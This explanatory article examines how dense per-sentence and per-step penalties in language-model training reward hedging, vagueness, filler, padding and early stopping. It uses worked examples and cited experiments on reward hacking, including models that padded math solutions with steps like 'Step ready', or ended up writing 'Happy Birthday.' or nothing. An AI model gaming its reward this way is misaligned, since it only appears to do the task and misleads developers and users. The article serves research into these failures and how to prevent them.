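# How Dense Per-Sentence Penalties Push Language Models Toward Hedging and Filler

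## What sentence-level feedback is and how it trains a model

Sentence-level feedback trains a language model by scoring each sentence, factual claim or reasoning step of an answer separately. The usual alternative, whole-answer feedback, gives the complete answer a single score. Developers use sentence-level feedback mostly to reduce factual errors and faulty reasoning, often through penalties that lower the reward when a sentence contains a fault. *From Refuse to Richness* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that rewards which penalize unsupported claims can also teach models to answer less.

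Suppose someone asks a chatbot, "Who first climbed Mount Everest, and by what route?" The table shows two possible answers, scored by a simple checker that takes off one point for every sentence containing a false statement.

| Answer | Sentence | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Specific | Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay made the first confirmed ascent, on 29 May 1953. | 0 |
| Specific | They belonged to a British expedition under John Hunt. | 0 |
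| Specific | They climbed from Tibet, by the north ridge. | −1 |
| Guarded | Mount Everest is among the most famous mountains in the world. | 0 |
| Guarded | Many people have tried to climb it over the years. | 0 |
| Guarded | The first ascent probably took place around the middle of the twentieth century. | 0 |
| Guarded | Accounts of early climbs can differ, so it is a good idea to check a reliable source. | 0 |

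Hillary and Tenzing actually climbed from Nepal, over the South Col and up the southeast ridge, so the specific answer scores −1. The guarded answer scores higher, at 0, although it names no climber and no route. Most people who wanted to know would be better off with the specific answer, even with its mistake. Adding a point for each faultless sentence does not fix the ranking, since the specific answer would then score 1 and the guarded answer 4.

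### How a score changes what a model writes

A language model produces text one token at a time (a token is a word or a piece of one), drawing each from a set of probabilities over possible next tokens. Reinforcement learning adjusts those probabilities. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, describes the loop: the model writes answers to a batch of prompts, a scoring system rates them, and an optimizer changes the model's weights slightly in response. In its simplest form the change in the weights is proportional to

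Ψ × ∇ log π(token | text so far)

Here π is the probability that the model gives to the token, the gradient ∇ is the direction to move the weights to make that token more likely, and Ψ is a number that measures how well things turned out. The update makes the token more likely if Ψ is positive and less likely if Ψ is negative. Over thousands of batches, wording that led to higher scores becomes more common.

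Training can therefore only strengthen wording that the model already produces sometimes. Some of the sampled answers to the Everest question will contain general remarks and words like "probably", because these are common in ordinary prose. The correct route will appear only if the model has at least partly learned it.

The score often comes from a reward model, a second model trained on people's choices between pairs of answers. It gives each answer a number, and the gap between two numbers determines the predicted probability that people prefer the higher-scoring answer. In the standard version Lambert describes, a gap of 0 means an even chance and a gap of 2 means about 88%. The number only approximates what users want, and Lambert warns that optimizing too hard for it eventually makes the model being trained less useful.

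Many developers therefore add a penalty for drifting away from the starting model. *Only Say What You Know* (2026), a paper on factual accuracy in long answers, gives the usual objective, which is to maximize the average of

r(x, y) − β × KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, the KL term measures how far the model's probabilities have moved from those of a frozen reference copy, and β sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty is a good defence against gibberish that happens to score well. It is probably a weaker one against hedging, because a model that already hedges fairly often does not have to move far to hedge more. Lambert also notes that many developers of reasoning models now switch the penalty off.

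Three training algorithms recur in the experiments on this subject:

- Proximal policy optimization (PPO) trains an additional network to estimate how much reward each point in an answer is likely to lead to, and limits how far one update can move the model.
- Group relative policy optimization (GRPO) does without that network. It samples several answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward with the group's average.
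- Direct preference optimization (DPO) needs neither a separate reward model nor a reinforcement learning loop. As Lambert explains, it works from pairs of answers, one chosen and one rejected, and widens the gap in probability between them.

### Why developers want local scores

In its standard form, GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from an answer's reward, divides by the standard deviation, and applies the result to every token of the answer. If the model samples four answers to the Everest question, and the specific one gets a reward of −1 while the three guarded ones get 0, the mean is −0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Every token of the specific answer then gets roughly −1.7, including the climbers' names and the date, which were right.

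Researchers call this the credit assignment problem. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), another textbook, says that when a long answer receives one final reward, it remains hard to know which tokens were responsible. Zhang's survey of the field, *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026), describes treating all tokens equally as a crude approximation, but one that works for shorter texts. Texts have become much longer, though. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 averages about 23,000 tokens on problems from a 2025 mathematics competition. Zhang counted 56 methods for assigning credit more finely in papers from January 2024 to July 2026.

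*Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) includes an example in which a model is asked whether water boils quicker at high altitudes. The model answers in two sentences, saying that water takes longer to boil there and that the reason is its lower boiling temperature. A whole-answer reward model scores the answer −0.35. Sentence-level scoring gives the first sentence +0.3 for relevance and −0.5 for factuality, and the second +0.3 and +0.5, with a further +0.3 at the end because the answer is complete. The training signal then separates the bad sentence from the good one. Sentence-level scores can also speed up learning. When Wu and colleagues trained a model to avoid toxic language, toxicity fell in fewer steps with these scores than with one score per text.

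"Dense" feedback can mean that rewards are assigned locally or only that the answer is checked locally. The system of Wu and colleagues assigns a reward to the last token of each sentence or other segment. Many factuality methods instead check each claim separately but give the model one reward for the whole answer. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026), for example, marks each claim as correct or incorrect, adds up the marks, subtracts a small fixed penalty for each claim, and trains with GRPO on the total. If a model trained this way starts to hedge, the cause may be what the checker counts, but it cannot be the placement of rewards on individual segments.

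### Where local scores come from

People can supply sentence-level feedback directly. Wu and colleagues asked workers to mark text that was irrelevant, repetitive or incoherent, text that was wrong or unverifiable, and any important information that was missing. Missing information has no span to mark, so that label applied to the whole answer. Workers seldom agreed on exactly where an error began and ended, but they agreed reasonably well on whether a sentence contained a factual error, so the researchers scored factual accuracy by sentence. Labeling took about six minutes per question, the same as ranking whole answers.

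For mathematics and other reasoning tasks, developers train process reward models, which score each step of a solution. In the common scheme that Lambert describes, a correct step is labelled +1, a neutral one 0 and an incorrect one −1. A step can be labelled correct without bringing the solution any closer. *Stop Rewarding Hallucinated Steps* (2026) applies the idea to questions about a supplied text by splitting the model's reasoning into sentences and using a checking model to score whether each one is faithful to the text.

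A language model can also judge answers by following written instructions. If it compares two answers overall, its feedback applies to the whole answer. A checklist makes its verdicts more local. Wang and colleagues write a list of required and optional key points for each question and reward answers for covering them. Theirs is the only source here that checks for specific good content, and it would catch the guarded answer's failure to name a climber.

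Most of the work on factual accuracy, however, relies on automatic claim checking. Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, broke model-written biographies into "atomic facts", meaning short statements with one piece of information each, and checked them against Wikipedia. They had found whole sentences too coarse a unit, because 40% of the sentences by ChatGPT mixed supported and unsupported facts. The resulting score is factual precision:

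factual precision = supported claims ÷ all claims

ChatGPT scored 58%. Min and colleagues point out that the formula doesn't measure how much an answer covers, so a model that writes fewer facts or often declines to answer may score higher.

SAFE, the Search-Augmented Factuality Evaluator, uses a search engine instead of Wikipedia (*HalluLens*, 2025). It also rewrites vague references and drops claims that seem irrelevant to the question. VeriScore (Song, Kim and Iyyer, 2024) extracts only claims that evidence could plausibly prove true or false. When Song and colleagues tested SAFE's relevance filter on 211 claims, it removed 11% of them, but more than half of the removed claims were relevant.

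### One sentence through a claim checker

Take the faulty sentence from the specific answer: "They climbed from Tibet, by the north ridge." VeriScore would handle it in four stages.

1. Extraction. A language model sees the question, the sentence and a few neighbouring sentences. Its instructions are to list verifiable facts, each about a single event or state, with names in place of pronouns and with time and place where needed. It might return "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay climbed Mount Everest from Tibet in 1953" and a matching claim about the north ridge. The instructions exclude opinions, hypotheticals and advice, and for a sentence with nothing else in it the model writes "No verifiable claim."
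2. Search. Each claim goes to Google as a query, and the program collects the titles, snippets and links of up to ten results.
3. Verification. A language model compares the claim with the results. Every part of the claim must have support, and nothing may contradict it. Pages on the 1953 climb describe a route through Nepal, so both claims fail.
4. Scoring. VeriScore combines factual precision with a measure of coverage, which is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, with a ceiling of 1. K is the median number of claims that the tested models produce on that kind of question.

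The specific answer might yield five claims, three of them supported (the ascent with its date, the British expedition, and its leader), for a precision of 60%. The guarded answer might yield only two, that many people have tried the climb and that the first ascent came around mid-century. Both are supported, so its precision is 100%. With K at 5, the combined score (the harmonic mean of precision and coverage) is 0.60 for the specific answer and 0.57 for the guarded one. Including coverage puts the specific answer ahead, but only by 0.03, a small margin between a useful answer and a nearly useless one.

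VeriScore's verification stage can penalize a true but obscure detail as heavily as a falsehood, because it merges contradicted and inconclusive claims into one "unsupported" class. Song and colleagues had human annotators check 320 claims against search results. The annotators found 55% supported, under 3% contradicted, and the rest inconclusive. Vague claims can also be marked unsupported. Some of the inconclusive claims were too general to check, like "Martha had passed away."

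Until recently these checkers were too slow to use during training. In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) cut the time to check one answer from about two minutes to under five seconds, mainly by running the steps in parallel, and used the faster checker to compute rewards as the model trained.

### Hedges, caveats, vagueness and filler

The guarded answer contains four habits that are easy to confuse. A hedge is wording that weakens commitment to a claim, like the "probably" in "probably took place". A caveat is a separate warning or qualification, such as the advice to check a reliable source. Vagueness replaces a specific claim with a broader one that is harder to prove wrong, such as "around the middle of the twentieth century" instead of "29 May 1953". Filler is true or harmless material that does not help answer the question, like the sentence on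 how famous Everest is. *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?* (2026), a study that reran several training methods, similarly defines "filler claims" as supported but irrelevant.

None of these is a fault in itself. George Mallory and Andrew Irvine disappeared high on Everest in 1924, and nobody knows whether they had reached the top, so "They may have reached the summit" is more accurate than a flat yes or no. A hedge is warranted when its strength matches the real uncertainty, whether in the evidence or in the model's own knowledge. If a model gets a certain kind of date right six times in ten, "probably" is warranted. Adding "probably" to a date the model reliably knows only takes information away from the reader.

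### Three ways to avoid a penalty

A developer who penalizes the route sentence wants the model to correct it to "They climbed from Nepal, by the southeast ridge." A model that does not know the route can write this only by luck, but it can still avoid or shrink the penalty in any of three ways.

The model can weaken the claim. "They may have climbed from Tibet" and "They climbed by one of the main ridges" are both harder to mark as false than the original. Whether the change raises the model's reward depends on how the checker treats hedged and vague wording.

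A model can dilute a false claim by surrounding it with safe sentences. Five more true claims about Everest would raise the specific answer's factual precision from 60% to 80% without correcting anything. Adding sentences helps when the score is a share or an average, but a score that only subtracts points for errors doesn't reward them.

The model can instead leave the claim out, which raises precision to 100% because the three remaining claims are all true. The results of Min and colleagues suggest that a model could raise its precision a good deal by stopping early and by declining to write about obscure people. In the biographies they studied, facts later in the text were markedly less accurate, and ChatGPT's precision fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

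Developers should want some of this behavior, because a model that can't reliably give the route should express doubt or leave the route out. It becomes a problem when the same habits spread to facts the model would get right, and whether sentence-level penalties cause that spread is an open question. The arithmetic above shows only which habits certain scores would reward. To establish that the penalties themselves have an effect, an experiment would have to show that a trained model adopted these habits, and did so more than a similar model trained on whole-answer feedback.

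## How adding up sentence scores changes what a model writes

A checker that scores an answer sentence by sentence produces a list of scores, but training needs a single number to increase. The aggregation rule turns the list into that number. A developer can add the scores up, average them or keep only the lowest. If the developer simply attaches a reward to each sentence, training uses the sum, which *Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes as the standard choice in reinforcement learning.

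The rule for combining sentence scores affects which way of avoiding a penalty raises the overall score most. Simple arithmetic is enough to compare diluting false claims with leaving them out.

### One answer under five rules

Suppose an answer has five sentences, each making one specific claim that the model has an 80% chance of getting right, so on average one is false. The model could also add five safe sentences, which are true but irrelevant and certain to pass. The table gives the average score of the original answer and four alternatives, assuming that the checker makes no mistakes and that the errors are independent.

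| Aggregation rule | Five specific claims | Five specific, five safe | Four specific claims | Five safe sentences | Empty answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, −1 per false sentence | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 | 0 | 0 |
| Mean, −1 per false sentence | −0.20 | −0.10 | −0.20 | 0 | undefined |
| Sum, +1 per pass and −1 per fail | 3.0 | 8.0 | 2.4 | 5.0 | 0 |
| Minimum, −1 per false sentence | −0.67 | −0.67 | −0.59 | 0 | undefined |
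| Supported claims ÷ (all claims + 1) | 0.67 | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.83 | 0 |

When the score is a sum of penalties, safe sentences don't change it. Deleting a specific claim raises the score by 0.2 points on average, and deleting even a claim that is 99% reliable raises it by 0.01. The model therefore maximizes its expected score by writing nothing that could be false. The checker in the Everest example worked this way, so a blank page would have scored the same as the guarded answer.

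Averaging the penalty over sentences rewards padding. Adding five safe sentences to the five claims halves the expected penalty, from 0.2 to 0.1, and adding 45 lowers it to 0.02, with each addition helping less than the one before. Deleting one of the five claims doesn't change the average, because all are equally risky. But if four claims were 90% reliable and the fifth only 40%, deleting the fifth would also halve the penalty, and most readers would prefer the answer without it. *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025) similarly averages factuality scores over the steps of a model's reasoning, and adds a reward for a correct final answer. Extra safe steps could raise the average towards the score of a safe step but not above it, and they would not increase the reward for the final answer.

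The score has no such ceiling when each passing sentence adds a point and each failing one subtracts a point. A safe sentence adds 1 and a specific claim adds 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 on average, so including either raises the expected score until the answer reaches its length limit. At that limit, replacing a specific claim with a safe sentence raises the expected score by 0.4.

Under the minimum, an answer's score is the score of its worst sentence, so padding doesn't change it. Cheng and colleagues train models on a version of this rule for mathematics. All five claims are correct only 33% of the time, which is why the average score is −0.67. With ten such claims, the chance falls to 11%. The minimum therefore prevents a model from offsetting a bad sentence with padding, but puts heavy pressure on it to make few claims.

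The last rule in the table is one term of the reward that Chen and colleagues use to train models for factual accuracy. They add 1 to the total number of claims to avoid dividing by zero, but this also favours longer answers. A wholly true answer scores 0.5 if it has one claim and 0.98 if it has fifty, whereas ordinary factual precision would give both a perfect score. A model can therefore raise its score by padding an answer rather than stopping early. If four of an answer's five claims are supported, adding five more supported claims raises its score from 4 ÷ 6, or 0.67, to 9 ÷ 11, or 0.82. An answer made up of just five safe sentences with no specific claims scores slightly higher still.

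Which padding works depends on what the checker counts. VeriScore would not count the advice to consult a reliable source, but a true, irrelevant fact about Everest would add to both the numerator and the denominator of the fraction. A checker that scores every sentence would give credit for both.

### Penalties alone lead to short answers

Simply adding up per-sentence penalties favours short answers and, at the extreme, empty ones. The penalties encourage filler only when combined with a second factor.

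Scoring can favor filler if it averages the penalties, gives credit for passing sentences, or is combined with a length requirement. Suppose an answer must have ten sentences and its score is still a plain sum of penalties. Ten specific claims would lose 2 points on average, five specific claims with five safe sentences would lose 1, and ten safe sentences would lose none. The length requirement need not be explicit. Combining the penalties with a reward model that tends to prefer longer answers would have much the same effect.

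Some developers discourage filler by penalizing length. *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning* (2025) combines a checklist of facts with a penalty for long or redundant answers, and adds the score of a preference reward model to keep the text readable. A length penalty lowers the score for true claims as well as filler, so its size needs care. In the example above, with a point for each pass and a point off for each fail, subtracting another 0.7 per sentence would leave each safe sentence with 0.3 points and each specific claim with -0.1 on average, so the model would score highest by dropping the claims and keeping the filler.

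A better scoring rule could make particular ways of gaming the score less rewarding, but there is a theoretical reason to doubt that any rule would prevent them all. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) call a training reward "hackable" if some change in behavior can raise the reward while making the result worse by the true goal, or the reverse. Their example is a robot whose owner cares equally about three rooms but rewards it only for cleaning the attic. The robot scores higher by cleaning just the attic than by cleaning the other two rooms, which the owner would prefer. A score based only on false sentences has the same defect because it doesn't measure whether the answer is relevant or complete.

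Skalse and colleagues proved that when an agent may adopt any policy, including random mixtures of actions, two rewards can avoid this conflict only if they rank all policies identically or one of them is constant. They acknowledge that their definition is strict, since a reward counts as hackable if even one change in policy would raise it while lowering the true reward, whether or not training would find that change.

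### The bicycle that went in circles

Researchers met the same difficulty long before anyone trained chatbots this way. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) taught a program to balance on a bicycle and then ride to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't punish it for riding away. The program rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point, according to a passage from their paper quoted in Klassen's (2016) lecture slides, *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. It earned a reward on the part of each circle that headed towards the goal and received no penalty on the rest.

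Klassen reduces the problem to four positions in a row with a goal at the end. The rider loses 1 point for each move and earns 100 for reaching the goal. To help the rider learn, a trainer adds 3 points for every move in the right direction. A move forward now earns 2 points and a move back loses 1, so going forward and back gains 1 point. The rider can repeat this forever but can earn the 100 points for reaching the goal only once.

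Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out how to add guiding rewards without changing the best policy. Each state s gets a number Φ(s), called its potential, which might represent how close it is to the goal. The extra reward for moving from s to s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is a discount factor that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 1, a path through states s₁ to sₙ collects

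[Φ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + [Φ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + … + [Φ(sₙ) − Φ(sₙ₋₁)] = Φ(sₙ) − Φ(s₁)

Every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. This is called a telescoping sum. In Klassen's example, the four positions have potentials of 0, 3, 6 and 9, and the goal has 9. A step forward between positions earns 3 and a step back loses 3. Circling now gains nothing, and every route from the first position to the goal earns the same 9 extra points.

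Ng and colleagues also showed that this form is necessary in general. Any other change to the reward, except rescaling it, may make a worse policy score highest unless the developer knows more about the environment.

### What the theorem permits for text

Rewriting each sentence score as a difference of potentials would not cure padding, because any sentence score already is one. If Φ is the running total of an answer's marks so far, each new mark is the change in Φ. The theorem protects the best policy through its condition on the final state. When γ is 1, the usual version gives that state a potential of 0, whatever path led there. Running totals don't meet this condition, because answers finish with different totals. With a point for each pass and a point off for each fail, the example's specific answer finishes with 3 points on average and the padded one with 8.

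To satisfy the theorem, a developer would have to subtract the running total of sentence scores when the answer ends. Overall, the sentence scores would then neither reward padding nor penalize false sentences, and only the whole-answer reward would separate a good answer from a bad one.

Potential-based rewards can help a model find answers that already score well under the whole-answer reward, but Müller and Kudenko (2025) point out that the benefit depends on the learner's initial value estimates and on the rewards from the task itself. In the basic form of GRPO, which compares only the totals of several answers, the extra rewards would cancel out and have no effect. A per-sentence penalty is usually meant to change which answer scores best, and an extra reward that does this cannot have the guarantee that comes with potential-based rewards.

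Telescoping can limit padding even without the full guarantee. *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning* (Gao, Xu et al., 2024) uses it in a method called Delta, which stops the total reward for a mathematical solution from growing with the number of steps.

### When stopping pays and when continuing pays

The bicycle earned its extra reward only when it moved in the right direction, but simpler rewards can also distort behavior just by being always positive or always negative. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) studied this in imitation learning, where an agent learns to copy an expert. A second network, the discriminator, estimates the probability D that a move came from the expert, and the agent's reward depends on D. One common formula for the reward, −log(1 − D), is never negative, while another, log D, is never positive.

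With the non-negative formula, an agent can collect more reward by delaying the end of the task. Kostrikov and colleagues give an example where the expert moves from a first position to a second and then to the goal. An agent that steps back once and repeats the first move collects the reward for that move twice. With their figures and a discount of 0.99 per step, the detour earns about 1.06 and the direct route 0.77. A later paper, *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020), calls this "survival bias".

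The bias can be strong enough to replace learning from the expert. Kostrikov and colleagues fixed the discriminator's output at 0.5, so that every move earned the same positive reward, and trained an agent on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. The agent reached about a third of the expert's score without seeing any demonstrations, because staying upright is most of the task in Hopper. On robot-arm tasks that required speed, the always-positive reward failed completely, even with 600 demonstrations.

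Negative rewards have the opposite effect. In another method that Kostrikov and colleagues examined, the discriminator could easily distinguish beginners from experts, so rewards early in training were mostly negative. Agents commonly learned to end the episode early instead of imitating the expert. The usual set-up gives zero reward for everything after the episode ends, so an agent scores higher by stopping whenever continuing would lose points.

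A language model also controls when it stops, because it can produce a token that ends the answer. It scores higher if it stops when the next sentence would lose points on average and continues when the next sentence would gain them. Under GRPO, adding a point to every answer's total doesn't affect training, but adding a point to every sentence's score does. Marks of 0 and −1 become 1 and 0, and the padded answer, which used to tie with the specific one, now beats it 9 to 4.

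Kostrikov and colleagues dealt with the bias by learning a reward for the end state instead of leaving it at zero. The closest equivalent for text is a score for the finished answer, such as the completeness reward that Wu and colleagues give after the last sentence. Suppose a complete answer earned 1.5 points on top of the summed penalties. The five specific claims, if they answered the question, would then score 0.5 in total on average. The empty answer and the five safe sentences would both stay at 0.

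The comparison with robots has other limits. The bicycle kept returning to the same spot, but an answer never returns to an earlier state, because Cheng and colleagues define the state as the prompt plus everything written so far. A model can still collect the same reward for one bland sentence after another, but only if the scorer doesn't penalize the repetition. A scorer that takes the earlier text as input can mark the tenth remark about Everest's fame lower than the first. Every answer also has a maximum length, so a model can't pad forever the way a bicycle can circle.

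The starting points also differ. Kostrikov's agents began with no skill and could easily learn to give up early. A chatbot begins with fluent answers, and a drift penalty would discourage an empty answer far more than an answer with one fewer claim or one more safe sentence. If summed penalties do affect such a model, they are more likely to shorten its answers modestly than to silence it. The older experiments bear on stopping and padding, but they offer little guidance on whether a model will start writing "possibly", because an agent controlling a bicycle has no way to hedge.

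### How large the penalties are

Even if the aggregation rule stays the same, raising the penalty relative to the reward can turn an incentive to include specific claims into an incentive to omit them. Suppose a passing sentence earns 1 point and a false one loses P points. A safe sentence earns 1 whatever P is, while a specific claim with an 80% chance of being right earns 0.8 − 0.2P on average. That average is 0.6 at P = 1, zero at P = 4, and −0.4 at P = 6, where the best-scoring answer leaves out all such claims.

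Krishnan and Evans (2025), in *RLNVR*, report a problem of this general kind in a small project. They trained a very small model, with half a billion parameters, to write social media posts about news articles. A post received a higher reward if it resembled posts that had done well on Bluesky, and typical rewards were between 0.1 and 0.8. In the first run, the posts were varied for about 80 training steps and then became more alike. After step 100, all eight posts in a batch consisted of the same headline and link.

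Krishnan and Evans responded by adding more penalties. By the end, a post could lose points for copying the prompt, resembling other posts in its batch, repeating itself, containing suspicious patterns or being empty. Each penalty was between 0.1 and 0.3, but one post could trigger several, and by their count the total could reach 0.85, more than the best typical reward. The model began to echo its prompts, then its standing instructions, and then any familiar text. They concluded that it had learned to avoid penalties instead of seeking rewards, and they cut the penalties by 60–75%.

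The explanation is plausible. If a lively post would earn 0.6 but risks losing 0.85, and a dull one would earn 0.3, the lively post has the higher expected score only when the chance of that loss is below about 35%. Echoing had a penalty of 0.2 to 0.3, but one predictable penalty could still lower the expected score less than the risk of several.

This remains one team's observation, and the penalties applied to whole posts, not to sentences. Besides cutting the penalties, Krishnan and Evans rewrote the instructions that the model had been repeating, and they did not compare runs that differed only in penalty size. They suggest that seeing the same instructions repeatedly was part of the cause. Their figures also conflict, because they give 0.85 both as the harmful total and as the total after cutting the penalties from 2.8. Their rule of thumb, that combined penalties should not exceed half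 of a typical reward, would allow at most 0.4.

The collapse in the first run may not have come from penalties. Krishnan and Evans print the rewards for one batch of varied posts and one batch from the period when the posts were growing alike. Both average 0.36, though the rewards in the later batch vary less. Two batches are very little evidence, but they don't suggest that the safer posts received higher rewards. Once all eight posts were identical, they received the same reward, so the algorithm had no differences to learn from.

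## Padding in mathematical solutions scored step by step

Mathematics gives cleaner evidence than social media posts because a program can check a solution's final answer against the known one. If a model's step scores rise while its accuracy falls, training is rewarding something other than good mathematics.

In 2024 Gao and colleagues observed this padding in Qwen2-1.5B-Instruct, a small general-purpose model. They trained it with PPO and tested it on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems. In one run the model was rewarded only for a correct final answer. In another, a process reward model also gave each step a score between 0 and 1, and PPO maximized the sum of all the rewards.

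The process reward model was trained on automatic labels. For each step in a sample solution, a larger model wrote eight continuations from that point, and the step counted as correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. An empty remark can easily pass this test, because the larger model is about as likely to reach the right answer after the remark as before it.

### "Step ready"

As training went on, the solutions grew much longer and had many more steps. Accuracy fell from 24.9% before training to 11.2% after one pass through the training questions. When training rewarded only correct answers, accuracy rose to 30.6% instead.

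Gao and colleagues print one of the padded solutions, to a problem that asks for the tenth term of the sequence 1, 3, 9, 15, 25, 35. The model's first five steps are "Understand pattern", "Find known numbers", "Establish formula", "Plug numbers into formula" and "Solve". They score between 0.93 and 0.98, although none of them contains a calculation. Much later steps include "Step ready" (0.12), "Step nothing" (0.13) and one that is just an emoji (0.20). The solution's total reward was 146.42. Since a correct answer earned 5 points and a step could earn at most 1, the solution must have had more than 140 steps.

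The process reward model scored "Step ready" near the bottom of the range. Even so, at 0.13 points each, 39 such steps earn as much as a correct answer. The training also included a penalty for drifting away from the starting model, but the emoji still appeared.

A third run added a learned score for the whole solution instead of for each step. Its accuracy was 30.6%, the same as with correctness alone, and its solutions did not get longer. This is some evidence against step-level scoring, but a whole-solution score is also less dense, and it is given only once per solution, so it can't grow with length.

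Gao and colleagues then tested the incentive to pad without training a model. They lengthened a correct solution by adding nonsense such as "Step done" at the end, repeating a middle step, or repeating the last sentence ("The answer is: 110"). Summing the step scores gave solutions with the first two kinds of padding far more reward than the original, and a fixed penalty per step did not reverse this. Repeating the last sentence enough times also raised the reward under that penalty. It raised the reward under averaged step scores too, presumably because the repeated sentence scored above the average.

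### Clip and Delta

The remedies that worked put a ceiling on the total. The first, called Clip, replaces each step's score r with

min(r − η, 0)

where η is a threshold that most steps should reach. Suppose η is 0.9. The five opening steps of the sequence solution then earn 0, and "Step ready" earns 0.12 − 0.9 = −0.78. In the tests with lengthened solutions, the reward under Clip kept falling as the repeats increased.

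Clip turns the process reward into penalties only, so in this experiment per-step penalties helped stop the padding. This is consistent with the earlier arithmetic, in which a plain sum of penalties favours short answers, while the 5 points for a correct answer discourage the model from stopping before it has one. However, Clip penalises filler only when the process reward model scores it below the threshold, so "Understand pattern", at 0.98, would receive no penalty.

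The second remedy, Delta, pays each step the difference between its own score and the next one's. For a solution with K steps, step k earns

- rₖ − rₖ₊₁ if k is less than K − 1
- rₖ if k equals K − 1
- 0 if k equals K, because the correctness reward already covers the last step.

If the sequence solution had stopped after its first five steps, which scored 0.98, 0.97, 0.96, 0.94 and 0.93, those steps would earn 0.01, 0.01, 0.02, 0.94 and 0 under Delta. The total is 0.98, the score of the first step, and it would be the same if a hundred more steps followed, so lengthening a solution did not lead to runaway reward.

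The trained model reached 30.3% on MATH with Clip, 30.7% with Delta, and 31.4% with both. Rewarding correctness alone had given 30.6%, so the two methods mostly restored lost accuracy. Across six models of 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, the combination beat correctness alone on MATH in five cases, each time by less than a percentage point. Gao and colleagues plot solution length only for runs without Clip or Delta. The evidence that these methods stop padding during training is therefore indirect, consisting of the tests on lengthened solutions and the recovered accuracy.

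Delta still scores every step, so its success suggests that dense feedback doesn't have to cause padding, and that the padding came from a total score that could grow without limit.

### Planning without solving

Cheng and colleagues, who call their training method PURE, ran into a related problem with a stronger scorer. They trained a process reward model on PRM800K, a dataset in which people had marked the individual steps of solutions as right or wrong. The model gives faulty steps negative scores, and it slightly outperformed earlier models on a standard test of finding the first error in a solution.

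One example is a nine-step attempt to rotate a complex number. The first three steps prepare for the solution, or "think", and the other six attempt it. Steps 5, 7, 8 and 9 are wrong. When training maximizes the sum of the step scores, a step's credit is its own score plus the scores of all later steps.

| Step | Part | Score | Credit under the sum | Credit under PURE's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
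| 1 | Thinking | 0.97 | 2.54 | −0.14 |
| 2 | Thinking | 0.75 | 1.57 | −0.19 |
| 3 | Thinking | 0.99 | 0.82 | −0.23 |
| 4 | Solution | 0.90 | −0.17 | −0.27 |
| 5 | Solution | −0.53 | −1.07 | −0.32 |
| 6 | Solution | 0.70 | −0.54 | −0.21 |
| 7 | Solution | −0.70 | −1.24 | −0.25 |
| 8 | Solution | −0.22 | −0.54 | −0.08 |
| 9 | Solution | −0.32 | −0.32 | −0.05 |

When the step scores are summed, the thinking steps get positive credit and become more likely, even though the attempt failed. Every solution step becomes less likely, including steps 4 and 6, which were correct but were followed by errors. Stopping after step 3 would have raised the total from 2.54 to 2.71, and more planning would have raised it further.

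Cheng and colleagues give an example of what a model trained this way eventually wrote. Asked to compute a sum of three trigonometric terms, it produced seven steps of advice, such as rewriting the terms with identities and combining the constants, but never put in the numbers. The steps closely resemble "Establish formula" and "Plug numbers into formula" from the earlier experiment, but they are written in full, fluent sentences.

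PURE replaces the sum with the minimum. If w is the worst step of an n-step solution, the credit for step t is

- min(rₜ, …, rₙ) if t is at or before w
- 0 if t comes after w.

In the example the worst score is −0.70, at step 7, so the first seven steps would each get −0.70 and the last two nothing. Cheng and colleagues implement this approximately, by reweighting the scores and then summing as usual:

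rᵢ* = rᵢ × exp(−rᵢ / T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(−rⱼ / T)

Lower scores get larger weights, and the total gets closer to the true minimum as the temperature T decreases. The table uses T = 1, which gives a total of only −0.14. At T = 0.1, the value used in training, the total would be about −0.66. In the table's last column, every step loses, and the first wrong step loses the most.

The two rules led to different results with the same process reward model. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a model specialized in mathematics, training on summed scores collapsed at update 25. By update 80, the average score on five mathematics benchmarks was around 30, down from 39.5 before training. With the minimum rule, the average rose to 49.3, slightly above the 48.3 from training on correct answers alone. The model also needed about 30% as many updates to reach the same accuracy on one of the benchmarks.

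The best average, 53.3, came from combining the minimum rule with a correctness reward on a tenth of the problems. This beat the correctness reward alone by 5 points, and 4.5 of those came from one benchmark, AMC23, but the combination also ranked first on the two other models trained. Adding the same correctness reward to summed scores did not prevent the early collapse.

### How models got around the minimum

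These averages all come from the best checkpoint of each run, so they don't show what happened later. With the minimum rule and no correctness reward, the model started to exploit the scores around update 270. Cheng and colleagues saw such exploitation in every run that relied on step scores alone. The model ended up writing "Thank you." or "Happy Birthday.", or nothing at all. Their explanation is that the process reward model reads from left to right, so its score for a harmless opening can't depend on whether a solution follows.

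The incentive is already present in the nine-step example, where the three thinking steps alone have a minimum of 0.75, compared with −0.70 for the full attempt. The model would have scored higher by not attempting the problem.

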